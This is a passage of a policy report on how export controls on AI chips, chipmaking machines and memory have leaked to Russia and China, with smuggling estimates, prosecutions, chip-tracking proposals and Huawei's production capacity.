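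At such prices, Russia can spend more on a good and still receive less of it. China's sales of ball bearings to Russia rose by 76 percent in value between 2021 and 2024 but fell by 13 percent in quantity, so each bearing cost about twice as much. The same may have happened with chips. Kossek and Stewart found that Russia was spending more on them and receiving slightly less by weight. Yet the premiums on chips from China are among the smallest on the list, perhaps because chips are so easy to move. The premium on Chinese machine tools, which are heavy and which Russia used to buy mostly from Western countries, has been near 300 percent.

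Kossek and Stewart take the rising costs as evidence that the controls work, but for weapons this is only partly convincing. A cruise missile costs a million dollars or more, so paying double for a few thousand dollars' worth of chips would hardly affect how many Russia can build. The same premium matters much more to a company fitting out a data centre, because chips make up most of the cost.

The supply disruption in the first months hurt Russia more than the higher prices it paid later. Imports collapsed in spring 2022, and Russian buyers didn't rebuild their supply until late that year. They had probably stockpiled some chips beforehand, since chip imports from the Netherlands, their main source, tripled to $63 million in December 2021. Quality also fell for a time. In October 2022 the newspaper Kommersant reported that 40 percent of the chips arriving from China were defective, compared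 with about 2 percent before the war.

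## Smuggled AI chips in China

The servers that reached Russia through Mumbai held about 8,000 H100s. China has probably received dozens of times as much computing power in breach of American controls. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the total had reached about 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that it was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power at the time and roughly a third of China's.

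Most of the documented smuggled chips come from two cases that have not yet been tried, and nobody knows how much smuggling has gone undetected. Estimates of the total therefore range from a fairly modest number to more than all the AI chips China bought legally or made at home.

### How the rules changed demand

Chinese companies had little need for smugglers at first, because they could legally buy the A800 and H800, which did AI arithmetic just as fast as the banned A100 and H100. In October 2023, BIS banned the A800 and H800 too, leaving the much slower H20 as the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy. Companies training large models then had good reason to pay extra for smuggled H100s.

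Chinese chips were a poor substitute. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, looked at 22 notable models that Chinese developers had built entirely in China and whose hardware was known, and found that only two were trained on Chinese chips.

In late 2023, CNAS researchers judged that smuggling was still fairly small but likely to grow. By July 2024, The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors of banned chips on online marketplaces, and a month later The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell them. Chinese customers also spent almost $18 billion on the legal H20. That must have bought nearly 1.5 million chips, but their combined computing power equaled that of only about 220,000 H100s.

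In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for the H20 as well, which cut off the main legal supply. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between then and July. Some of this surge would probably have happened without the new rule, because the most sought-after smuggled chip in those months was the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. That chip had never been legal to sell to China, and Nvidia had only recently begun shipping it in quantity.

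The US eased its restrictions on H20 exports to China in July 2025, and demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall. The Chinese government then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch could not tell whether demand for smuggled chips recovered.

The January 2026 rule, which made H200 licences easier to get, could have hurt smugglers more. An H200 is as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so a steady legal supply would have undercut smugglers selling chips of that generation, though not those selling Blackwells. But by December Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, as Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), so buyers who wanted a top Nvidia chip inside China again depended on smugglers.

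### The Supermicro servers

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors say the scheme began around 2024 and used a company in Southeast Asia to hide the real customers, according to Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

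The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that went to the front company. Prosecutors specify the value of servers that reached China only for April and May 2025, which they put at $510 million. They also allege that most of the other servers ended up in China, because the front company could not have stored or used so many. Epoch's count implies a price of about $31,000 per chip, so $510 million would have bought about 16,000 chips.

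American officials carried out inspections, but prosecutors say the defendants passed them by using fake servers after the real ones had left for China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The Justice Department called the fakes "non-working, physical replicas", as quoted in *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026).

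On October 8, 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the country and defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and is awaiting trial. Sun's plea makes it hard to argue that there was no scheme, because a conspiracy requires more than one person, but it does not prove that Liaw took part or that $2.5 billion of servers reached China.

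### Megaspeed's missing chips

Two months after the plea, prosecutors widened the case by charging Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese electronics executive, alongside Liaw and Chang (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). They allege that Shao paid for servers on behalf of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and its customers, and arranged for the servers to be shipped to China. They also say that some of these customers had ties to the Chinese military and that one of Shao's own companies develops parts for missiles and radar.

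Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) calls this the Trump administration's most definite allegation yet against Megaspeed. The indictment charges three men but not the company, and no court has tested the allegations against them.

Earlier suspicions came from a gap between Megaspeed's imports and its inventory. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's own staff had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at its sites. The roughly 50,000 chips unaccounted for could have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage, in transit or in another customer's data centre. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced Megaspeed's ownership and found a complicated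 set of owners who may have ties to China. This is suggestive but does not show where the chips went.

Nvidia eventually stopped shipping to Megaspeed. According to Fortune, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that it did so because Megaspeed had refused to open some boxes. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or Huang of taking part in the smuggling, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). Huang was still running Nvidia when prosecutors announced the new charges.

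### What the known cases add up to

Epoch collected every public allegation of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The allegations covered about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents.

| Case | H100e | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | Indictment, one guilty plea |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | Press reports of a stock count |
| Aperia and Li Ming | 15,600 | Allegations of diversion |
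| Three brokers in China | 9,200 | Press interviews |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| Others | About 2,000 | Mixed |

Supermicro and Megaspeed make up almost nine tenths of this total. The evidence is firmest for Hao Global, one of the smallest entries, because a plea deal supports the belief that its 1,776 H100s reached China. The two entries in the third row are together worth $390 million, the same value as the server fraud case that Singapore's prosecutors brought against three men in 2025.

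When Epoch published its count, the two biggest cases looked separate. Megaspeed did not seem to be the front company in the Supermicro indictment, and reports suggested that it bought from Nvidia and another server maker. December's indictment makes it less certain that the cases are separate. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were in the servers in the Supermicro case, the total would drop to about 171,000 H100e. That is the most extreme possibility, and there may be no overlap.

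### From known cases to a total

Epoch estimated the total in two ways. The diversion method starts from the known cases outside China and makes two adjustments. It cuts the alleged total because some allegations will be false or exaggerated, and then divides by the share of smuggling that reporters and investigators have detected:

*total smuggled = alleged chips × accuracy of the allegations ÷ share detected*

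Epoch's middle value is 80 percent for accuracy and about 25 percent for detection, though the detection range runs from 10 to 80 percent (a note in the same report gives the upper figure as 60). These rates are educated guesses. Nobody has measured how much chip smuggling gets noticed, so Epoch looked at tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where they detect about a third.

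The estimated total depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators are assumed to detect. If they detect 80 percent, the total is 282,000 H100e, of which about 226,000 were detected. If they detect 10 percent, the same detected amount implies a total of 2.3 million H100e.

Epoch's diversion estimates are lower because it allowed for the possibility that some of the chips in the two largest cases did not reach China. It assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers did, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Using the middle of each range reduces the total for the known cases to about 191,000 H100e, or 153,000 after the adjustment for accuracy. The last two columns of the table are then close to each other.

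| Share detected | All allegations at face value | Two largest cases discounted | Epoch's diversion estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 282,000 | 190,000 | 180,000 (low end) |
| 25% | 900,000 | 610,000 | 530,000 (median) |
| 10% | 2.3 million | 1.5 million | 1.6 million (high end) |

The match is not exact, partly because Epoch ran thousands of simulations with random values for each input instead of multiplying midpoints.

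The resale method estimates smuggling from sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise for customers. It multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an estimate for buyers who arrange their own imports. Epoch assumed that there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, that each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and that about 82 percent of smuggled chips went through them. If 75 dealers sold 1,600 chips each, they would have sold 120,000 chips, and direct imports would bring the total to nearly 150,000.

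For 2025, Epoch widened its estimate of the number of dealers to 20 to 200, because reporters had published fewer counts. It also allowed for much larger sellers in the months when the H20 needed a licence. One dealer, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in that time. The resale method gives a median estimate of about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

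Epoch then averaged the results, giving more weight to the diversion method because its cases come with specific quantities. The combined range, 290,000 to 1.6 million, is narrower than either method's own range. It probably understates the true uncertainty somewhat, because the narrowing is fully justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. They probably are related, since some of the same brokers appear in both sets of evidence and both methods depend on reporting by a few newspapers.

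### The leak share

Calculating the leak share from these totals also requires an estimate of China's legal and domestic supply. Epoch says the known allegations equal about a quarter of that supply, which implies that it is roughly 1.2 million H100e. The leak share is then 19 percent at the low end of Epoch's range, 35 percent at the median and 57 percent at the high end.

The 1.2 million figure is also uncertain because it includes Chinese-made chips, which outsiders struggle to count. The median leak share would be 31 percent if the real figure were 1.5 million, and 40 percent if it were 1 million. The calculation also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which has mostly been legal.

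CNAS estimated a far lower share for 2024. Its median estimate was that smuggled chips made up 10 percent of the computing power China acquired that year for training models, and 6 percent of what it acquired for running them. CNAS assumed somewhat less smuggling, but most of the difference seems to come from a larger estimate of the total computing power China acquired. If its 103,000 H100e of smuggled chips were a tenth of the total, China would have acquired about a million H100e in 2024 alone, nearly as much as Epoch's figures imply for all legal and domestic supply through 2025.

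The main smuggling estimates are fairly close to each other. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, extended CNAS's 2024 figure to 2025. Epoch compiled the medians below.

| | CNAS (2024), ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch's figures are higher mainly because it assumed that smugglers carried newer chips, with Blackwells making up roughly half of those smuggled in 2025. Each Blackwell has more than twice the computing power of an H100. This also explains why Epoch's estimate of smuggled computing power tripled from 2024 to 2025 while the number of chips rose by only two thirds.

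The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's number and Epoch borrowed CNAS's assumptions about dealers. If CNAS was badly wrong about how many chips a typical dealer sells, much of that error carried over to the other two estimates. CNAS's estimate for 2024 ranged from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand.

In its one separate check, CNAS found 132 advertisements for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. But sellers can exaggerate, and several can advertise the same shipment.

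C4ADS searched official documents and found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. The chips came as part of larger contracts, through companies that lacked the usual credentials. C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

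At about $30,000 per chip, those shipments and purchases come to around 500 chips, less than 1 percent of Epoch's median. We can infer little about the total from them, because C4ADS could count only chips named in documents. But they do show that institutions can get chips when they need only a modest number. Fifty-six chips are too few to train a leading model, but enough for a few laboratories to run and adapt existing ones.

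### Price, delay and scale

Smuggled chips are expensive, but not prohibitively so for a company that might otherwise have to train its models on much slower chips. Epoch says they can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. One broker sold servers worth about $50 million for $103 million, while another charged $230 million for servers worth about $180 million, a premium of only 28 percent. A Chinese electrical appliance company paid a third broker $120 million for 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 each.

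The Financial Times reported in September 2024 that Nvidia's AI chips cost less to rent in China than in the United States. That would be surprising if smuggled chips sold at a high premium, but some of the chips for rent could have been older ones that Chinese companies imported before the controls.

The delay has also been short. Prosecutors date the first diverted B200s to April 2025, within months of the chip going on sale. Measured by delay, the control has failed, since a Chinese buyer with enough money can get the same chip in the same year as an American buyer.

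Export controls may have done better at limiting the size of clusters. One dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. The largest single deal that Epoch lists from the Chinese market is for 4,800 H100s. Those chips could have trained Llama 3.1 405B in about nine months if they all ran together without interruption. The Supermicro servers could have supplied a far larger cluster, but the public evidence does not show whether they went to one customer or many.

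### Why such large machines get through

Smuggling AI servers should be harder than smuggling phones or microcontrollers. A server with eight chips weighs more than a person, needs special power and cooling, and comes from one of a few manufacturers. A smuggler moving 10,000 chips has to obtain 1,250 of these servers and ship them across at least one border.

The profits make smuggling worthwhile. At $31,000 per chip, an eight-chip server costs about $250,000, so selling it at a 50 percent premium leaves about $125,000 to divide among everyone involved. CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, compared with an annual budget of $55 million for enforcing all American export controls.

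Large orders also attract less suspicion than they once did. Cloud companies that few people had heard of a year earlier now routinely buy thousands of AI chips, so a front company can pose as one of them. Chips may pass from their designer to a server maker, then to a distributor and a cloud company, and each knows mainly its own customer. Huang told senators that chips probably leaked from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". That may be true of most cases, but Supermicro, whose co-founder was charged, buys directly from Nvidia.

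Dealers in China do not have to hide, because they are breaking American law rather than Chinese law. Many of those who spoke to reporters said they used foreign shell companies and simple tricks such as labelling shipments as tea or toys. If such false labels work, customs officers are inspecting few shipments.

### More inspectors and better inspections

BIS has few people to catch chip smugglers. In late 2023 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, where many of the suspected front companies operate. Its enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even after 2022, when it took on the controls on Russia and the new ones on China. CNAS supported a White House request to raise the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million, and argued that fines would cover the cost. One of the 2024 smuggling cases alone could have led to a penalty of more than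 $200 million.

More staff would help most if they also changed how they inspect. In the Supermicro case, machines that did not work allegedly fooled inspectors, and switching them on would have exposed the fraud. Inspectors could also read each chip's identification number electronically and compare it with the manufacturer's records. Nvidia has its own checks, and the appliance company's order for 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff, but the company still got the chips.

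The think tank CNAS proposed requiring sellers to notify BIS whenever a controlled AI chip leaves the country, moves between foreign countries or changes owner. BIS would then know who was supposed to have each chip, which it currently has to work out after something goes wrong. CNAS also recommended rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on an American securities fraud programme that pays them 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. Such rewards suit chip smuggling well because moving thousands of servers takes many people, and a share of a $200 million fine may persuade one of them to report it.

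### Asking a chip where it is

Location verification would let a chip's owner prove that it is not in China. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply signed with a secret key that only it holds. The landmark server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so the round trip sets a limit on the distance:

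*greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2*

If a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. It cannot be in China, because the country's southern tip is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

The method works poorly near China's border, since a reply from a data centre in northern Vietnam could look much like one from southern China. It also fails if someone extracts a chip's secret key and uses it elsewhere. A smuggled chip can also stay offline, but it then stops responding, so investigators know which chip is missing and who bought it. In the Megaspeed case, they needed a manual count to find out that 50,000 chips were unaccounted for.

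In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who has worked on the issue, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when reporters asked about it.

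Nvidia's actions suggest that at least some monitoring is feasible. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor chips across their data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Its use was optional at first, and Converge Digest reported Nvidia's assurance that it contained no tracking hardware or remote off switch. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software for customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. The requirement is aimed at the right companies, but the software cannot report on servers that a dishonest operator ships to China unopened. To detect those, somebody would have to compare the chips that report with the chips Nvidia sold.

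### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making some form of tracking compulsory. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved a version in March 2026. By July the bill was likely to become part of the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding it and two other chip bills to the final package. Scott had not signalled support before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress had not passed the package as of early December, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

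The act would not necessarily lead to location verification. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed several acceptable methods, including location checks using landmark servers, periodic audits at the customer's site, and certificates from American companies that keep control of their own chips. The version the House committee approved in 2026 also includes audits and location checks, and leaves the choice to the Commerce Department.

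Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, so a company could prepare before the inspectors arrived. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the Supermicro allegations support the point. Surprise inspections would not be enough, though, if the replicas were already in the racks. Location checks on every chip would give the department much better protection, with inspectors visiting the sites where chips stopped responding.

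The deadlines are also long. The committee's version gives the department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism, and chip designers have been releasing a new generation about once a year. The requirement would apply only to chips exported or transferred from then on, not to the hundreds of thousands that are probably in China already.

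## Chip factories, chipmaking machines and memory

China also makes its own AI chips. If it could make enough good ones, it would hardly need smugglers, and a ban on Nvidia's chips would mainly reduce Nvidia's sales. The United States and its allies therefore also restrict the machines, memory and factory services needed to make AI chips. China has obtained a good deal of all three, partly by breaking the rules and partly by buying before they took effect, but it has never obtained the most important machine.

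### From design to finished chip

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. Logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold the data. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM, as Epoch AI explains.

Engineers lay out billions of transistors with design software. A chip factory then builds them in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film and another, the lithography machine, projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating. Etching machines cut the pattern into the film, and ion implanters shoot charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. The factory repeats these steps for dozens of layers, checking for flaws as it goes, and then cuts the wafer into individual chips, called dies.

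Finer patterns fit more transistors onto a die. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while EUV machines use 13.5. A factory without EUV can still print fine details by exposing the same layer several times, but every extra pass takes time and may spoil the wafer.

Memory makers produce HBM by stacking thin memory dies and wiring them together vertically. A packaging plant then mounts these stacks and the logic dies side by side on a base with thousands of tiny connections.

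| Step | Main suppliers outside China | China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Domestic programs for parts of the work |
| EUV lithography | ASML alone | A prototype that has made no chips |
| Immersion DUV lithography (the best DUV type) | ASML, Nikon | First machines in production |
| Etching and deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Capable domestic firms |
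| Advanced logic dies | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | SMIC, with a 7-nanometre process |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT and XMC, starting up |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | Experienced domestic firms |

A product can be a poor chokepoint even when few companies supply it. Three companies dominate chip design software, but customers can keep using a program they already have, or copy it. The US government restricted sales of this software to China in May 2025 and lifted the restriction in early July during trade talks.

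### Huawei loses TSMC

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC could still make Huawei's chips in Taiwan. A year later BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to the company's designs, and in September 2020 TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei.

Huawei's phone business collapsed. It shipped about 240 million phones in 2019. Market researchers put its shipments at about 190 million in 2020, when it briefly outsold every other maker, and 35 million in 2021. Some of the fall came from the sale of Honor, which shipped about 40 million phones in 2021, but the two companies' combined shipments that year were still more than two thirds below Huawei's 2019 total. Losing Google's apps in 2019 also hurt Huawei's sales outside China.

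In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone with a processor made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC had made the chip on a 7-nanometre process using DUV machines. This was a real achievement, and many commentators took it as proof that the controls had failed. But the process was older than the 5-nanometre one TSMC had used for the chip in Huawei's flagship phone of late 2020. Huawei shipped about 46 million phones in China in 2024.

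AI chips are harder to make than phone chips because their dies are so much larger, and one defect can ruin a die. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of dies without one shrinks exponentially with their size:

*yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)*

In an example from Epoch AI, a Huawei phone die of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70 percent. The logic die in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip, covers about 665 square millimetres, so at the same defect density its yield would be 18 percent. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports a similar actual yield, citing a source who said that about 16 of the 80 dies on each SMIC wafer, or 20 percent, were fully functional.

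### The dies TSMC made anyway

For a time Huawei avoided this problem by having TSMC make the dies. The orders came through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and the wafers cost roughly $500 million, according to Epoch AI. TSMC cut Sophgo off in October 2024, after a research firm found a TSMC die inside an Ascend chip. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, counted nearly 3 million that matched Sophgo's design, according to heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei received more than 2.9 million. The officials gave only a minimum, so the three figures are compatible, and the true number is probably nearer 3 million.

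Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two of these dies, and CSIS's industry sources said about three quarters of the finished packages worked. Two million dies would therefore make about 750,000 working 910Cs, and 2.9 million would make nearly 1.1 million. Huawei used some of the dies singly in the weaker 910B, so these are estimates of how many 910Cs the dies could yield, not how many Huawei built.

At about 0.76 H100e per chip, the dies were equivalent to between 570,000 and 830,000 H100e. Epoch's middle estimate for all the Nvidia chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100e. One intermediary at one factory may have added as much to China's computing power as all that smuggling, although Huawei still had to obtain memory for the chips.

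In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Foundry Rule, which makes factories treat advanced chip orders as restricted unless they come through approved companies. CSIS thought the rule would probably shut Huawei out, but warned that an approved design company might be tempted to pass orders through. Patel and colleagues believed that eight months later Huawei was still getting server processors and network chips from TSMC through shell companies. TSMC faced a possible fine of more than $1 billion.

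### Buying before the deadline

The controls on HBM gave buyers even more warning. Bloomberg reported the plan in August 2024, BIS announced the rule on December 2, and sellers had until December 31 to comply. Patel and colleagues calculate that Samsung alone sent China 11.4 million stacks of HBM, 7 million of them in that last month. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. CSIS argues that the government's compromise on controls gave up the advantage of surprise.

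Most of these purchases seem to have been legal, so they do not count towards the leak share. Smuggling continued on a smaller scale. Patel and colleagues allege that two distributors of Samsung products shipped non-working chips to China with usable HBM attached. Epoch AI bases its estimates of this trade on unusual jumps in the distributors' revenue and calls the estimates "highly speculative".

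Chinese companies stocked up on chipmaking machines too. According to CSIS's sources, SMIC had enough ASML immersion DUV machines by the end of 2024 to process 85,000 wafers a month. It had bought them before Dutch controls took effect in 2023. A shortage of American etching, deposition and inspection machines limited its output of 7-nanometre chips. The memory maker CXMT bought years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected the US to add it to the Entity List, which the US had still not done by September 2025.

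Differences between allied governments made this easier. When the United States tightens its rules, Japan and the Netherlands often follow about six months later or not at all, and Chinese buyers place rush orders in the meantime. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei went from buying almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 to spending $7.3 billion on it in 2024, which made it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. Huawei uses some of the machines in its own factories and takes others apart to copy them.

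The best-documented illegal sale was small by comparison. Between November 2020 and July 2022, the American company Applied Materials used its South Korean subsidiary to send, or try to send, ion implanters to SMIC 56 times, according to BIS's order in the case. BIS had added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) values the equipment at about $126 million, less than 2 percent of what Huawei alone spent on machines in 2024.

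Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum, and to audit its own compliance twice. BIS (2026) called this the second-highest penalty it had ever imposed, but ranked by amount it would be third, after the $1 billion ZTE agreed to pay in 2018 and the $300 million Seagate paid in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei. The settlement came more than three and a half years after the last shipment and did not recover the implanters from SMIC, though it should make other manufacturers more careful.

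### Why no EUV machine has reached China

No EUV machine has ever gone to China. CSIS's sources said that ASML was "poised to ship" some in early 2020 and that SMIC planned to develop its process with European research laboratories. The Dutch government, under American pressure, never granted an export licence.

An EUV machine would be far harder to smuggle than a server. It weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in about 40 freight containers. ASML sold only 44 of them in 2024, to a handful of chipmakers, and its engineers work at its customers' factories, so they would soon notice a missing machine. A front company that can pass for a new cloud provider could hardly pass for an unknown manufacturer of the world's most advanced chips.

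Running a stolen machine might be harder still. It makes its light by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second with a laser, which turns them into a hot plasma. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and be focused by mirrors instead of lenses. Tin gradually dirties the light source's largest mirror, which then has to be cleaned or replaced. ASML's teams take months to install a machine, and the company supplies parts and software afterwards. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML had told Dutch officials it could disable the machines remotely.

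Knowledge of how the machines work has spread more easily. In 2023 ASML accused a former employee in China of stealing technical data. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine that could produce EUV light but had made no working chips. Eight months later, James (2026) reported in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that this was still the case.

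### China's own machines and memory

In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a separate EUV light source and said that 90 percent of its parts were made in China. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the light source produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. ASML needed about 250 watts before chipmakers could use EUV in mass production. At 15 watts, a machine would expose wafers at roughly a seventeenth of the speed possible at 250 watts.

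A light source is only one part of the machine. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a commercially usable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspected that the announcements were partly meant to persuade the US government that its restrictions were pointless. Ahn said that a South Korean company that makes EUV sources for inspection equipment could make similar claims, but that they would mean little for commercial chip production.

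China has made more progress with DUV. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported that the country began producing its own immersion machines in July 2026. James puts the target at five a year, compared with ASML's 130. The Chinese machines would make SMIC less dependent on ASML for the type of machine it already uses, but would not let it print finer patterns. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade.

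Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best. CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and was on course for 30,000 by the end of 2026. Epoch estimates that CXMT, with a small contribution from its rival XMC, will supply enough HBM for about 240,000 of Huawei's newest chips in 2026.

Huawei has adapted by making two versions of that chip, the Ascend 950. The 950DT has HBM, while the 950PR has slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic than generating the answer. Epoch's estimates for 2026 show that Huawei still depends on foreign suppliers.

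| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips use foreign memory, and those chips supply around two fifths of the total computing power. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year.

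In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would make fewer AI chips in 2026 than in 2025 unless it smuggled in more memory. Their estimate that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips was about right. But they thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading models, and Huawei is putting it into half of its output. A shortage of one part can hold back a chip designer for less time than outsiders expect if the designer will accept a worse chip.

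### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

By Epoch AI's median estimates, Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026 but account for less than 4 percent of the computing power, because Nvidia's chips are much faster.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100e, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's share reaches only 6 percent even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges. The new Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Its arithmetic is also slower than the older 910C's, probably because Huawei moved production from TSMC to SMIC. Huawei cut the size of each logic die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, which would raise the yield in the earlier example from 18 to 35 percent.

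Huawei does better in some other respects. The 950DT matches the H100's memory speed, and at a likely price of $20,000 it offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Huawei also links far more chips into one system. It already sells systems of 384 chips and plans to ship one with 8,192 by the end of 2026, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72. But congestion can slow data moving between distant chips in such a large system, and Huawei has not published the figures that would show by how much.

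If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it could make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch also tried an extreme case in which Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei's output would rise to only 11 percent of Nvidia's, because its slower logic dies would then limit it as well.

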